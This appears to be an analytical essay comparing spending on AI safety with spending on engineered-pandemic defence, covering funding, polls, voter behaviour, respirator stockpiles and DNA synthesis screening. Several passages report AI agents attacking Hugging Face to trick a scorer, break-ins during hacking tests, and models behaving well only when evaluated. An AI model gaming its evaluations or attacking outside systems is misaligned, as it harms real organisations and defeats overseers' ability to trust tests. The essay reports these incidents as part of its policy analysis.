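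Small projects still compete for very little money. The grantmaking.ai team received 581 applications for a $1 million round in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but according to Manifund, the money covered only 33 projects, at about $30,000 each. One round is weak evidence about the whole field, but it does suggest that small projects can be short of money even with a billion dollars at the largest funder, because a grant-maker who has to spend $13 million a year has little time for requests of $30,000.

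The grants expected for 2026 are less than 1 percent of the roughly $280 billion a year that Jones recommends. But nobody has shown that the field could usefully spend close to that much, so his figure is a better guide to what people should be willing to pay for safety than to how much more the field needs now.

The speed of AI progress is a better reason to think a gap remains. The UN panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle grows three- to eightfold a year, while the safety workforce has grown by about 40 percent a year. Nobody knows how many researchers are needed for a given level of AI ability, so the two rates don't measure the gap. But because senior researchers take years to train, the field could fall behind even if it had all the money it could spend.

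### Money that depends on AI companies

Critics also object that much of the money comes from people who profit from AI. This applies more to the funding expected in later years than to current funding. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about 14 percent of the grants expected in 2026, and the main fortune behind Coefficient comes from Facebook. In Chuzeville's scenario for 2028, all the new money comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders.

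Donors like these may sincerely want AI to be safe and still be reluctant to fund work that would hurt the companies they own. An organisation that hopes for their money may also become less willing to criticise those companies, even if no donor asks it to, which is why independence matters. When Redwood Research helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, for example, it didn't depend on OpenAI for money because it had a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

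Some funders are trying to protect that independence. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its work on AI policy doesn't affect its finances.

These rules don't protect the field from a fall in AI companies' share prices. TNW argues that such a fall would cut the money for independent scrutiny just as the need for it grew. Funding would fall if the field comes to rely on donors who hold those shares. Whether the need would grow depends on why prices fell. If the cause was stalled progress in AI, the danger might be further off and the field would have more time. If the cause was a price war between companies whose models were still improving, safety researchers would have less money and no extra time.

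## Public attention, and the reasons for underspending

Spending on a risk doesn't always follow public attention. Donors had multiplied their spending on AI safety well before AI became a major public worry. Pandemics had the whole world's attention in 2020, but the US government has since begun to cut some of its defences against them.

### What the polls show

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults, 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). A rise that large is very unlikely to be chance. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*), but the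 September poll included about 1,300 people, so this smaller rise could be chance.

Many people also fear extinction, though how many depends on the question. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 27 percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a mid-September poll for Politico, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 percent saw a significant risk (The Blaze, 2026, *Poll*). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in October, 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The three questions are too different to show whether the fear grew over the summer.

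Few people seem to vote based on the risk from AI. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. That leaves about 2 percent who expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly one in 13 of those who expected it. This calculation is not Jain's, and it is rough because the figures are rounded. So people who think AI will probably kill everyone are hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a top issue. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities just before the November elections.

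Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), one of the standard lists of public worries, tracks 13 national problems, from inflation to domestic terrorism, but includes neither pandemics nor AI. This is weak evidence about public concern, since people can't express worry about a problem the pollster leaves out. The general press did cover engineered germs in September, but as a danger of AI. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) relays a Financial Times report that technology firms were scrambling to reduce the threat.

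News coverage of AI is less alarmist than the polls might suggest. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of headlines around the world, which found that most were neutral, though negative ones outnumbered positive ones. This finding describes the tone of the coverage, not the amount. A better sign of its reach is that 69 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

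### Fast promises on AI, slow ones on pandemics

Those calls came in September 2026. After an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI might wipe out humanity, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and SpaceXAI's head, Elon Musk, agreed with him that developers should pace their work. Later that month, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press. Axios and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models in August and again in September because of the incidents with its agents.

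President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology leaders at the White House at the end of September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The accord is voluntary. Politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have called for federal action, and Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, but Congress has done little so far. Some states have gone further, including New York, whose RAISE Act covers the most powerful AI models and takes effect in January 2027, according to WXXI News.

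The public seems to want more than this. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about eight in ten adults think it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But most people don't want AI stopped. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents said the United States had to develop AI faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, however, 73 percent put safe development ahead of staying in front of other countries, so politicians on either side can cite a poll that supports them.

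The White House accord came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. After COVID-19, governments took more than three years to adopt a pandemic agreement. The comparison is a little unfair, because a voluntary promise by a few companies is much easier to get than a treaty. Still, it is odd that promises came faster for a danger that has not killed people on a large scale than for one that had just killed millions.

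### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics think that AI catastrophe already gets too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. These critics worry that people who hear about extinction will care less about biased algorithms, fake videos and lost jobs.

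*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely various outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

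The items about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment.

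This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry, but only weak evidence about governments, where ministers have limited time and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites other researchers who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Critics also say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

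The public still worries about ordinary harms after the warnings of 2026. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers fear technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

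### Prevention that mostly protects other countries

Economists' standard explanation for why the world spends too little on preventing catastrophes is that prevention is a public good. Nobody can be excluded from the benefit, so everybody has a reason to let someone else pay. A country that stops a pandemic at its source protects every other country without being paid for it.

By Shulman and Thornley's figures, a US government that counts only its own citizens ignores more than 96 percent of the lives their package would save. A smaller country that did the same would ignore an even larger share.

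However, free-riding can explain why Britain spends too little, or why many countries didn't pay what they owed to the treaty against biological weapons, but not why the United States spends less than its own interests justify. The package passes the American cost-benefit test even when only benefits to Americans count, so if Shulman and Thornley's estimates are right, a selfish but well-informed US government would still spend far more than it does.

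AI has a version of the same problem, except that a country gives up competitive position instead of tax money. A country that slows its own developers is the only one to fall behind, but every country benefits from the added safety. Trump gives this kind of reason when he says that slowing down would help China.

### Whether voters reward preparation

Perhaps American governments underspend because voters don't reward them for preventing disasters. The best-known evidence comes from floods, storms and earthquakes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties and county equivalents between 1988 and 2004. They separated relief, which is mostly direct payments after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. They compared each county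 with itself over time so that lasting differences between places wouldn't distort the result.

Relief won votes. By their estimate, doubling relief spending in a county added about 0.3 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even though it seems to have been an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage, and they get there as follows:

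1. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was followed by about 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, counted as the three years before each election, so the extra 1 percent prevented about $49.4 million of it.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the extra 1 percent cost $6.7 million.
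4. Dividing one by the other gives $7.37 of damage prevented per dollar in a single cycle.
5. The benefits continue in later cycles but shrink as the defences wear out, and money later is worth less than money now. Adding them up gives about $15.

The value of a dollar could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, based on the uncertainty that Healy and Malhotra report for the first step. They do not give this range themselves. Even the low end is a good return. They warn that $15 is an average, and that the next dollar would achieve somewhat less if the government had already funded the most urgent projects.

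Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters encourage this imbalance. Voters can see relief payments but not the flood damage that a levee prevented. A levee also may not prevent any damage until the president who paid for it has left office.

All of this should apply even more strongly to engineered pandemics. A flood-prone town's defences will probably be tested again within a generation, but if better laboratory safety prevents a leak, nobody may ever know. Global spending fits the pattern, since yearly health assistance for COVID-19 was more than twice one estimate of what the world invests in preparedness.

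Later research suggests that politicians may be partly to blame. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* draws on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, and says that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. Both findings could be true if people support preparedness when asked about it but don't notice when their government pays for it. This fits a study by Bechtel and Mannino, which, according to WashU (2021), found that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they haven't been through a disaster.

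This explanation fits pandemics much better than it fits AI. No AI disaster has yet been large enough for a president to win votes with relief money, and slowing AI down would itself be popular. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said a slowdown would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad. But if only 6 percent of voters rank AI among their top issues, a politician who ignores the majority may lose few votes.

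### How people respond to very large numbers of deaths

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that 78 percent of its American sample thought human extinction would be bad. It then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was a larger loss than the step from zero to 80, because extinction also destroys the future. Among participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23 percent in Britain and 19 percent in the United States agreed with him.

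The rest seem to have been thinking of the people who would die. The British share who thought the last step was worse rose to 44 percent when the victims were zebras, and to 77 percent when participants read that survivors would go on to a very long and much happier future.

These results help explain why longtermist arguments have limited appeal, but not why governments neglect a danger to people alive today, since most participants expressed concern for those people. If anything, the public already holds the moral view that Shulman and Thornley's argument relies on.

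People give reducing the risk of extinction less priority when they compare it with other problems. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Yet when another group considered the subject by itself, 63 percent agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. Polls that cover only AI, as most of those in 2026 did, probably overstate how much people would give up to make it safer.

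Low estimates of the risk can't fully explain the ranking. The median American in these surveys put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant at 15 percent. But they said the chance would have to reach 30 or 40 percent before prevention deserved the top priority.

One experiment suggests that the number of deaths has little influence on such answers. Half of the 1,000 participants first gave a threshold for a disaster that would kill everybody in a city of a million people. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. If people had counted deaths, it should have fallen much further. Someone who would make the city the top priority only if its destruction was certain should, by the same standard, give priority to a 1 in 8,000 chance of losing all 8 billion people. (This arithmetic is not from Coleman and colleagues.)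 The median of 9.5 percent is 760 times higher than that.

The lower threshold also made no difference to how participants divided resources between extinction and other issues, and neither did 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be fairly fixed, whatever they believe about the odds. That fits Jain's poll, in which expecting extinction hardly affected how people ranked AI. But participants may also have doubted that spending more would work, a sensible reason to put the money elsewhere.

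A simpler explanation for the lack of public pressure is that people think far more is already being spent. The median American participant guessed that 2 percent of the world's income goes to reducing the risk of extinction, and thought the share should be 11 percent. Two percent of American income alone is about $560 billion a year, more than four times the broadest estimate of what the whole world spends on disease outbreaks.

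### Disasters that nobody remembers

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes because they have so little experience of them. He contrasts this with a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, in which people who each pursue their own interest ruin something they share. Societies can learn from repeated losses of that kind and agree on rules. Psychologists have a related explanation, the availability heuristic. People judge a risk by how easily they can recall examples, and they have none to recall for a catastrophe that has never happened.

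This fits engineered pandemics well. Governments spend much more to prepare for the kinds of outbreak they have seen than for a designed germ that could kill billions. But experience alone isn't enough to sustain spending, since the United States lost more than a million people to COVID-19 and still began cutting some of its defences five years after the pandemic started.

AI is the hardest case for Wiener's explanation. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, but more than a quarter of American voters called extinction likely even before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents that summer gave people something specific to recall, and unusually, AI companies' own leaders and researchers were warning about their products. Neither the incidents nor the warnings explain why, in March, 55 percent of Americans already expected AI to do more harm than good.

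AI may have become a public worry mainly because it affects people's ordinary lives. In March, 70 percent of Americans expected it to reduce the number of jobs, and 65 percent opposed a data centre in their community because of electricity costs, water use and noise. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. If this is right, Wiener's explanation still largely holds, because much of the attention in 2026 was a response to familiar harms. Engineered germs cause no comparable worries about jobs or electricity bills.

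### Money that follows the last disaster

Health officials often complain that money for preparedness rises after an outbreak and falls once people stop worrying. Spending clearly rose after COVID-19, but a fall is harder to show, because American spending on biodefence, broadly defined, is still higher than in 2019 after adjusting for inflation, despite the Trump administration's cuts.

Healy and Malhotra's data suggest that a disaster may change what governments prepare for more than how much they prepare. In the counties they studied, relief spending rose with the damage, but they detected no rise in preparedness spending. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, federal spending to prepare for natural disasters fell from $1.59 to $0.53 per person over an election cycle. Once they included grants to fire departments, most of which were related to terrorism, total preparedness spending doubled.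 The billion-dollar efforts on anthrax vaccines also look like preparation for a repeat of the last attack.

AI safety doesn't fit this pattern. Its funding grew about two hundredfold in under a decade without a disaster to prompt it, mostly because a few rich donors found the arguments convincing. Such donors don't need votes, so they can spend on problems most people have never thought about. This is probably the best explanation of why AI safety funding came before public attention, but it doesn't explain why so little of these donors' money went to biosecurity.

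### Developers in a race

Competition is a further explanation that applies mainly to AI. A company that spends an extra six months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer a world in which everyone tests for longer. When the heads of rival companies say in public that they should all slow down, and then go on releasing models, they are behaving much as this explanation predicts. (They might also just like the publicity.)

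Shulman and Thornley point out that competition can lead to recklessness even when developers are careful on average. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers honestly estimate the chance that releasing a new system will end in disaster, and their estimates are 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. Each would release it only if the risk were below 2 percent. The average estimate is about 10 percent, but the most optimistic developer releases the system anyway, and everybody bears the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the person who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

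Some people in the industry also pay to keep regulation light. Birnbaum reports that AI billionaires, including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections to support AI-friendly candidates and lobby for weaker rules. Probably no industry has as much to lose from better pandemic defences as AI companies do from regulation. Competition and lobbying can help explain why public alarm about AI has led mostly to voluntary promises, but they have little to do with the neglect of engineered germs.

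### Whether decision-makers simply think the risk is small

Most of these explanations assume that governments spend too little. A sceptic could say that there is no bias to explain, because officials have looked at the evidence for the risks from engineered pandemics and rogue AI, found it unconvincing and spent the money on other things.

Some people may pay little attention to these risks because they think the risks are small. Trump's description of AI warnings as a hoax suggests that he thinks the danger is slight, and David Thorstad takes a similar view of extreme biological risks. Superforecasters' estimates are low too. Psychological studies can't show whether the risks are in fact small, because a person may ignore a danger for bad reasons and still be right about its size.

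But a low estimate of the risk doesn't by itself justify low spending. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction, yet when asked how to divide a small amount of extra money among the dangers, they gave AI the largest share. If officials had rejected the spending after comparing its costs and benefits, they could presumably show the calculation. It seems more likely that most of them have never made one, especially for engineered germs, which few voters ask about.

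The sceptic's explanation is weakest for a pandemic like the last one, because that risk is clearly real. Shulman and Thornley's figures suggest that preventing one in five such pandemics would cover the cost of their measures. The US government's preparedness agency says that its office for developing vaccines and treatments needs about six times its current funding.

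## Whether more money would reduce the risks

A small budget is a reason to spend more only if the extra money would achieve something. The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework favours the smallest fields if returns to spending are logarithmic. Owen Cotton-Barratt defends that assumption but expects it to fail in very young fields. The first people to work on a problem may spend years building tools and training others, so the tenth million dollars could achieve more than the first.

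Some problems also take a minimum amount of effort to solve. Suppose that each person with a new disease infects 1.5 others. If cleaner air cuts transmission by 20 percent, that number falls to 1.2, and the outbreak grows more slowly. If it cuts transmission by 35 percent, the number falls to just under 1, and the outbreak dies out. A programme with half the money it needs might therefore deliver much less than half the benefit.

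A field may also be small because people looked at it and concluded that money wouldn't help. A bigger budget for the treaty against biological weapons, for example, wouldn't give it inspectors. So where possible, it is better to ask what a particular measure costs and how well it works. This is much easier for pandemics than for AI.

### Respirators

A reusable respirator is a tight-fitting rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. It protects against almost any airborne germ, even one nobody has identified, and someone designing a germ would find it much harder to get it past a filter than past a vaccine. A stockpile is meant to keep essential workers safe enough to go on supplying food, power and medical care. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis which found that in a pandemic as contagious as measles and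 as deadly as the 1918 influenza, disposable N95 masks would not be enough to keep indoor workers safe, but reusable respirators might be.

The US national stockpile holds mostly imported disposable masks, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk in Emergencies* (2025), and manufacturers can take months to increase production. The centre recommended in *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) that the government start by buying 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million.

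At that price, respirators for 50 million workers would cost $2.5 billion, plus filters, storage and replacements. (The calculations here are not the centre's.) The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the chance of a future pandemic at 4 to 11 percent or more over 20 years. If the chance is only 4 percent and the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, as COVID-19 did by one estimate, the expected loss is $640 billion. The respirators would pay for themselves if they prevented about 0.4 percent of that loss. Even if the full programme cost $50 billion, it would need to prevent only about 8 percent.

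The main uncertainty is whether workers would have respirators when they needed them and wear them properly for whole shifts. A respirator that doesn't fit or has spent 20 years in a warehouse may not protect the wearer. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two- to three-year campaign to persuade one government to buy enough respirators for a six-month worst case and to keep replacing old stock.

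### Early warning, cleaner air and vaccines

An early-warning system would sequence the genetic material in sewage, or in nasal swabs from travellers, and look for anything unfamiliar that was becoming more common. Sewage covers more people than swabs do, but it dilutes the signal.

Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow fast. If infections double every three days, a warning 30 days sooner comes when about a thousandth as many people have caught the disease. Returns to spending on the system would be roughly logarithmic. Ten times as much sequencing might detect a germ when it was a tenth as common, which would be ten days earlier at this growth rate, and the next tenfold increase would gain only another ten days.

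Early warning saves lives only if people can act on it. A country that also had a stockpile of respirators could hand them out before most workers were exposed, so each measure makes the other more valuable. Shulman and Thornley's example of safer laboratories and an observatory showed the opposite effect, because each measure left less risk for the other to reduce.

Equipment that cleans indoor air runs all the time, so it can protect people before anyone detects an outbreak. Ventilation and filters remove germs from the air, and ultraviolet light kills them. Laboratory tests show this clearly, but measuring how many infections the equipment would prevent in real buildings is much harder, since people also infect one another at close range and at home. Clean air alone couldn't stop a germ as contagious as measles. If each case infects 15 others, transmission must fall by 93 percent to end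 the outbreak. Fitting out millions of buildings would probably cost far more than stockpiling masks, but it would also reduce ordinary colds and flu every year.

Vaccine developers can make prototypes for each family of viruses, then adapt one when a new virus appears. This worked well against COVID-19, partly because scientists had already studied related viruses. It is less reliable against an attacker, who could choose a germ outside the prepared families or, as Kevin Esvelt fears, release many variants. Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late for people exposed in the first three months.

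How governments spend the money matters too. In *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, Swett and Patel argue for loosening the constraints on the US body that coordinates medical defences. They compare it with the Pentagon's research agency, which became less able to fund basic research after Congress restricted it to defence projects in 1973.

*The four pillars*, a plan for surviving a catastrophic pandemic, suggests that widespread protection in the early stages might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The plan would protect essential workers first, so that they can keep industry running and make more equipment for everyone else. If the estimate is even roughly right, the best parts of pandemic defence cost far less than the roughly $300 billion for pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package. This would answer much of Ord's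 complaint that they tested only the package as a whole.

### Rules on risky research

Governments can also lower the risk by not paying for research that creates dangerous germs. In July 2026 the White House ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that the policy also covers some research abroad.

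A rule like this costs little money, but it may keep scientists from learning things that would help them make vaccines. The Gryphon assessment's estimates of the risk of an accident in American research on potential pandemic germs range from 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. If pandemics as bad as COVID-19 otherwise have a 1 percent chance each year, the research would have to prevent one in ten of them to make up for the accident risk at the high estimate, but only one in 500 at the low one. (This comparison is not from the assessment.) The case for the ban is therefore strong if the high estimate is right and much weaker if the low one is.

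The policy allows scientists to design new germs on a computer unless the work involves certain foreign entities, but it applies once they plan to make one. Only 3 percent of the design tools had safety measures of their own in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. The policy also can't stop research done without federal money, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts at about a quarter of American work on human pathogens.

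### Synthesis screening

Most biologists who need a stretch of DNA order it from a company. This gives the company a chance to stop a dangerous design before anyone can build it. Screening usually works as follows:

1. The company compares the order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins.
2. If something matches, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use.
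3. They decide whether to make the DNA, and may report the order to the authorities.

Companies started screening DNA orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s, after scientists had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. The US government first issued guidance in 2010, and it was also voluntary (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win customers from one that doesn't. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, makes this complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and asks Congress to regulate his industry.

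Under a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, check orders with approved software, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

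The new US rules on synthetic DNA take effect in stages over 340 days, so they won't fully apply until October 2027. Before then, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to write standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the software and suppliers. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy told *Science* that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

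This is an unusually clear case in which a modest sum could matter. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn that without good ways to test screening software, a mandate could turn into paperwork that adds little security. Suppose that proper testing lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 by 1 in 100,000. That alone would be worth $160 million a year to the United States. (This calculation is not theirs, and nobody knows how large the reduction would be.)

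Screening can't stop someone who modifies a germ without ordering synthetic DNA, and the rules don't cover every product or the machines that laboratories already own. Esvelt welcomes the policy but thinks some of its wording leaves gaps. Screening software also needs constant updating. A 2025 study found that some AI-redesigned sequences could get past it in computer tests. Screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

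The larger problem is that the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, or suppliers that sell only to them. A future president could also weaken it. The previous framework, from 2024, was due to take full effect in October 2026. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

A law would be harder to undo and could cover everybody. The U.S. Senate bill *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to any company selling synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to American customers. It would require audits and unannounced tests, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, a small sum for a large firm. Mehta and Hopkins note that a proposed European law would allow penalties of up to 5 percent of annual worldwide revenue, or $15 million for a company with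 sales of $300 million.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA makers in calling for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A House bill followed in August. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine it with another bill and pass the result early in 2027.

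An American law would also affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases, and that rules covering everyone who sells to them might reduce the risk from about half of all orders. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without saying so.

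Screening by only some suppliers could achieve very little if attackers knew which ones to avoid, so Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants attackers to be unsure which suppliers screen. Its other targets for 2030 are that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen and that 90 percent recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both targets were met, an attacker who had to choose a supplier at random would have roughly a 72 percent chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9, assuming the 90 percent applies to the suppliers that screen).

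In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines, although Sentinel's strategy depends on it. They also acknowledge that screening may become less reliable as technology advances, in which case they might give it lower priority. For now, screening looks well worth funding, but not as a substitute for respirators and other defences that work after a germ has escaped.

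### What more money would buy in AI safety

More money for AI safety could pay for alignment research, for outside groups to evaluate new models, or for government staff to test models and enforce rules. Some of this would be very cheap compared with what is at stake. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had about 10 staff in 2025. If each person costs $500,000 a year, 20 more would cost $100 million over a decade. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, they would be worth their cost if they cut the chance of losing 5 billion people by about 1 in 6.5 million. (The staffing example is not Shulman and Thornley's.)

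If alignment research got more money, nobody could tell whether the extra work had reduced the risk from advanced AI. Before a pandemic starts, an engineer can measure how many particles get through a respirator's filter. Alignment research has no equivalent test, because a model may behave well in an evaluation and badly elsewhere, and the systems that worry people most don't exist yet. Researchers can measure whether a method makes today's models cheat less, but they have to guess whether it will still work on much more capable ones.

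People also disagree about how to spend the money. If the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a failure of ordinary security, as California's attorney general believes, the money should go to security staff and law enforcement. If the agents' aims were the deeper problem, better security would contain the next system for a while without fixing its aims. Both explanations are probably partly right, which is a good reason to fund both security and work on AI systems' aims, but it is unclear how much each should get.

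Outside evaluation depends on access as much as on money. Three investigators learned a lot about the July attack in six days at OpenAI, but a larger budget wouldn't have let them examine the incidents that their agreement excluded. A law that gave evaluators access could make spending on them more effective.

A post from the blog The Counterfactual argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars but that politics and the media can. By its figures, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the political arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000. The gap suggests that safety advocates could use more money in Washington. The case for spending on media is weaker. The post's example is a documentary about AI that had good reviews and an Oscar-winning director but sold only about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. The post attributes this to poor distribution,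 but the film may also have failed because few people wanted to see it.

AI systems might change these returns by doing some of the research themselves. Donors could then buy computing power instead of waiting years for new researchers to train, which would ease the field's worst shortage. Suppose a project takes a researcher 200 hours to run experiments and 50 hours to choose the question and check the results. If AI ran all the experiments, the researcher could finish five projects in the time that one takes now. If AI's work was harder to check and the 50 hours became 100, the researcher could finish only two and a half.

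Checking research done by AIs might be the hard part. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company to try to trick a scorer, and AIs with the same tendency might produce research that only looked like progress. AI labour is also most useful for questions with a clear measure of success, which many of the most important questions in alignment lack. Developers can use the same labour to make their models more capable, so cheap research wouldn't necessarily help safety catch up.

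### Comparing the two fields

Several pandemic defence measures could be bought now but have no buyer. The first 200,000 respirators would cost about 0.5 percent of the total that AI safety funders expect to grant in 2026, and the early protection described in *The four pillars* would cost slightly more than half of that total. AI safety has much more new money, but it has too few experienced people to spend it and less agreement on what works.

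This favours biology for a donor who thinks the two dangers are about equally large. A donor who accepts Ord's estimates thinks AI is about three times as dangerous, and might still prefer to spend on AI if the money could remove nearly as large a share of its risk. Nobody has good enough evidence about that share to settle the choice. The choice is easier for governments, which can afford both and are the natural buyers of national stockpiles. A donor may do more by paying for a campaign that persuades a government to buy respirators than by buying them directly.

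### How spending can backfire

Money for biodefence can increase the number of people and laboratories handling dangerous germs. If the US Justice Department is right about the anthrax letters of 2001, the attacker worked at an army biodefence laboratory. The Defense Department also mistakenly shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and other countries for years, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. A similar mistake with a contagious germ could start a pandemic.

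Spending on AI safety can also add to the risks. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins that Anthropic found in its records both began in tests of models' hacking ability. Developers need such tests to learn what their models can do, but paying for more of them without better containment would probably lead to more attacks on real organisations.

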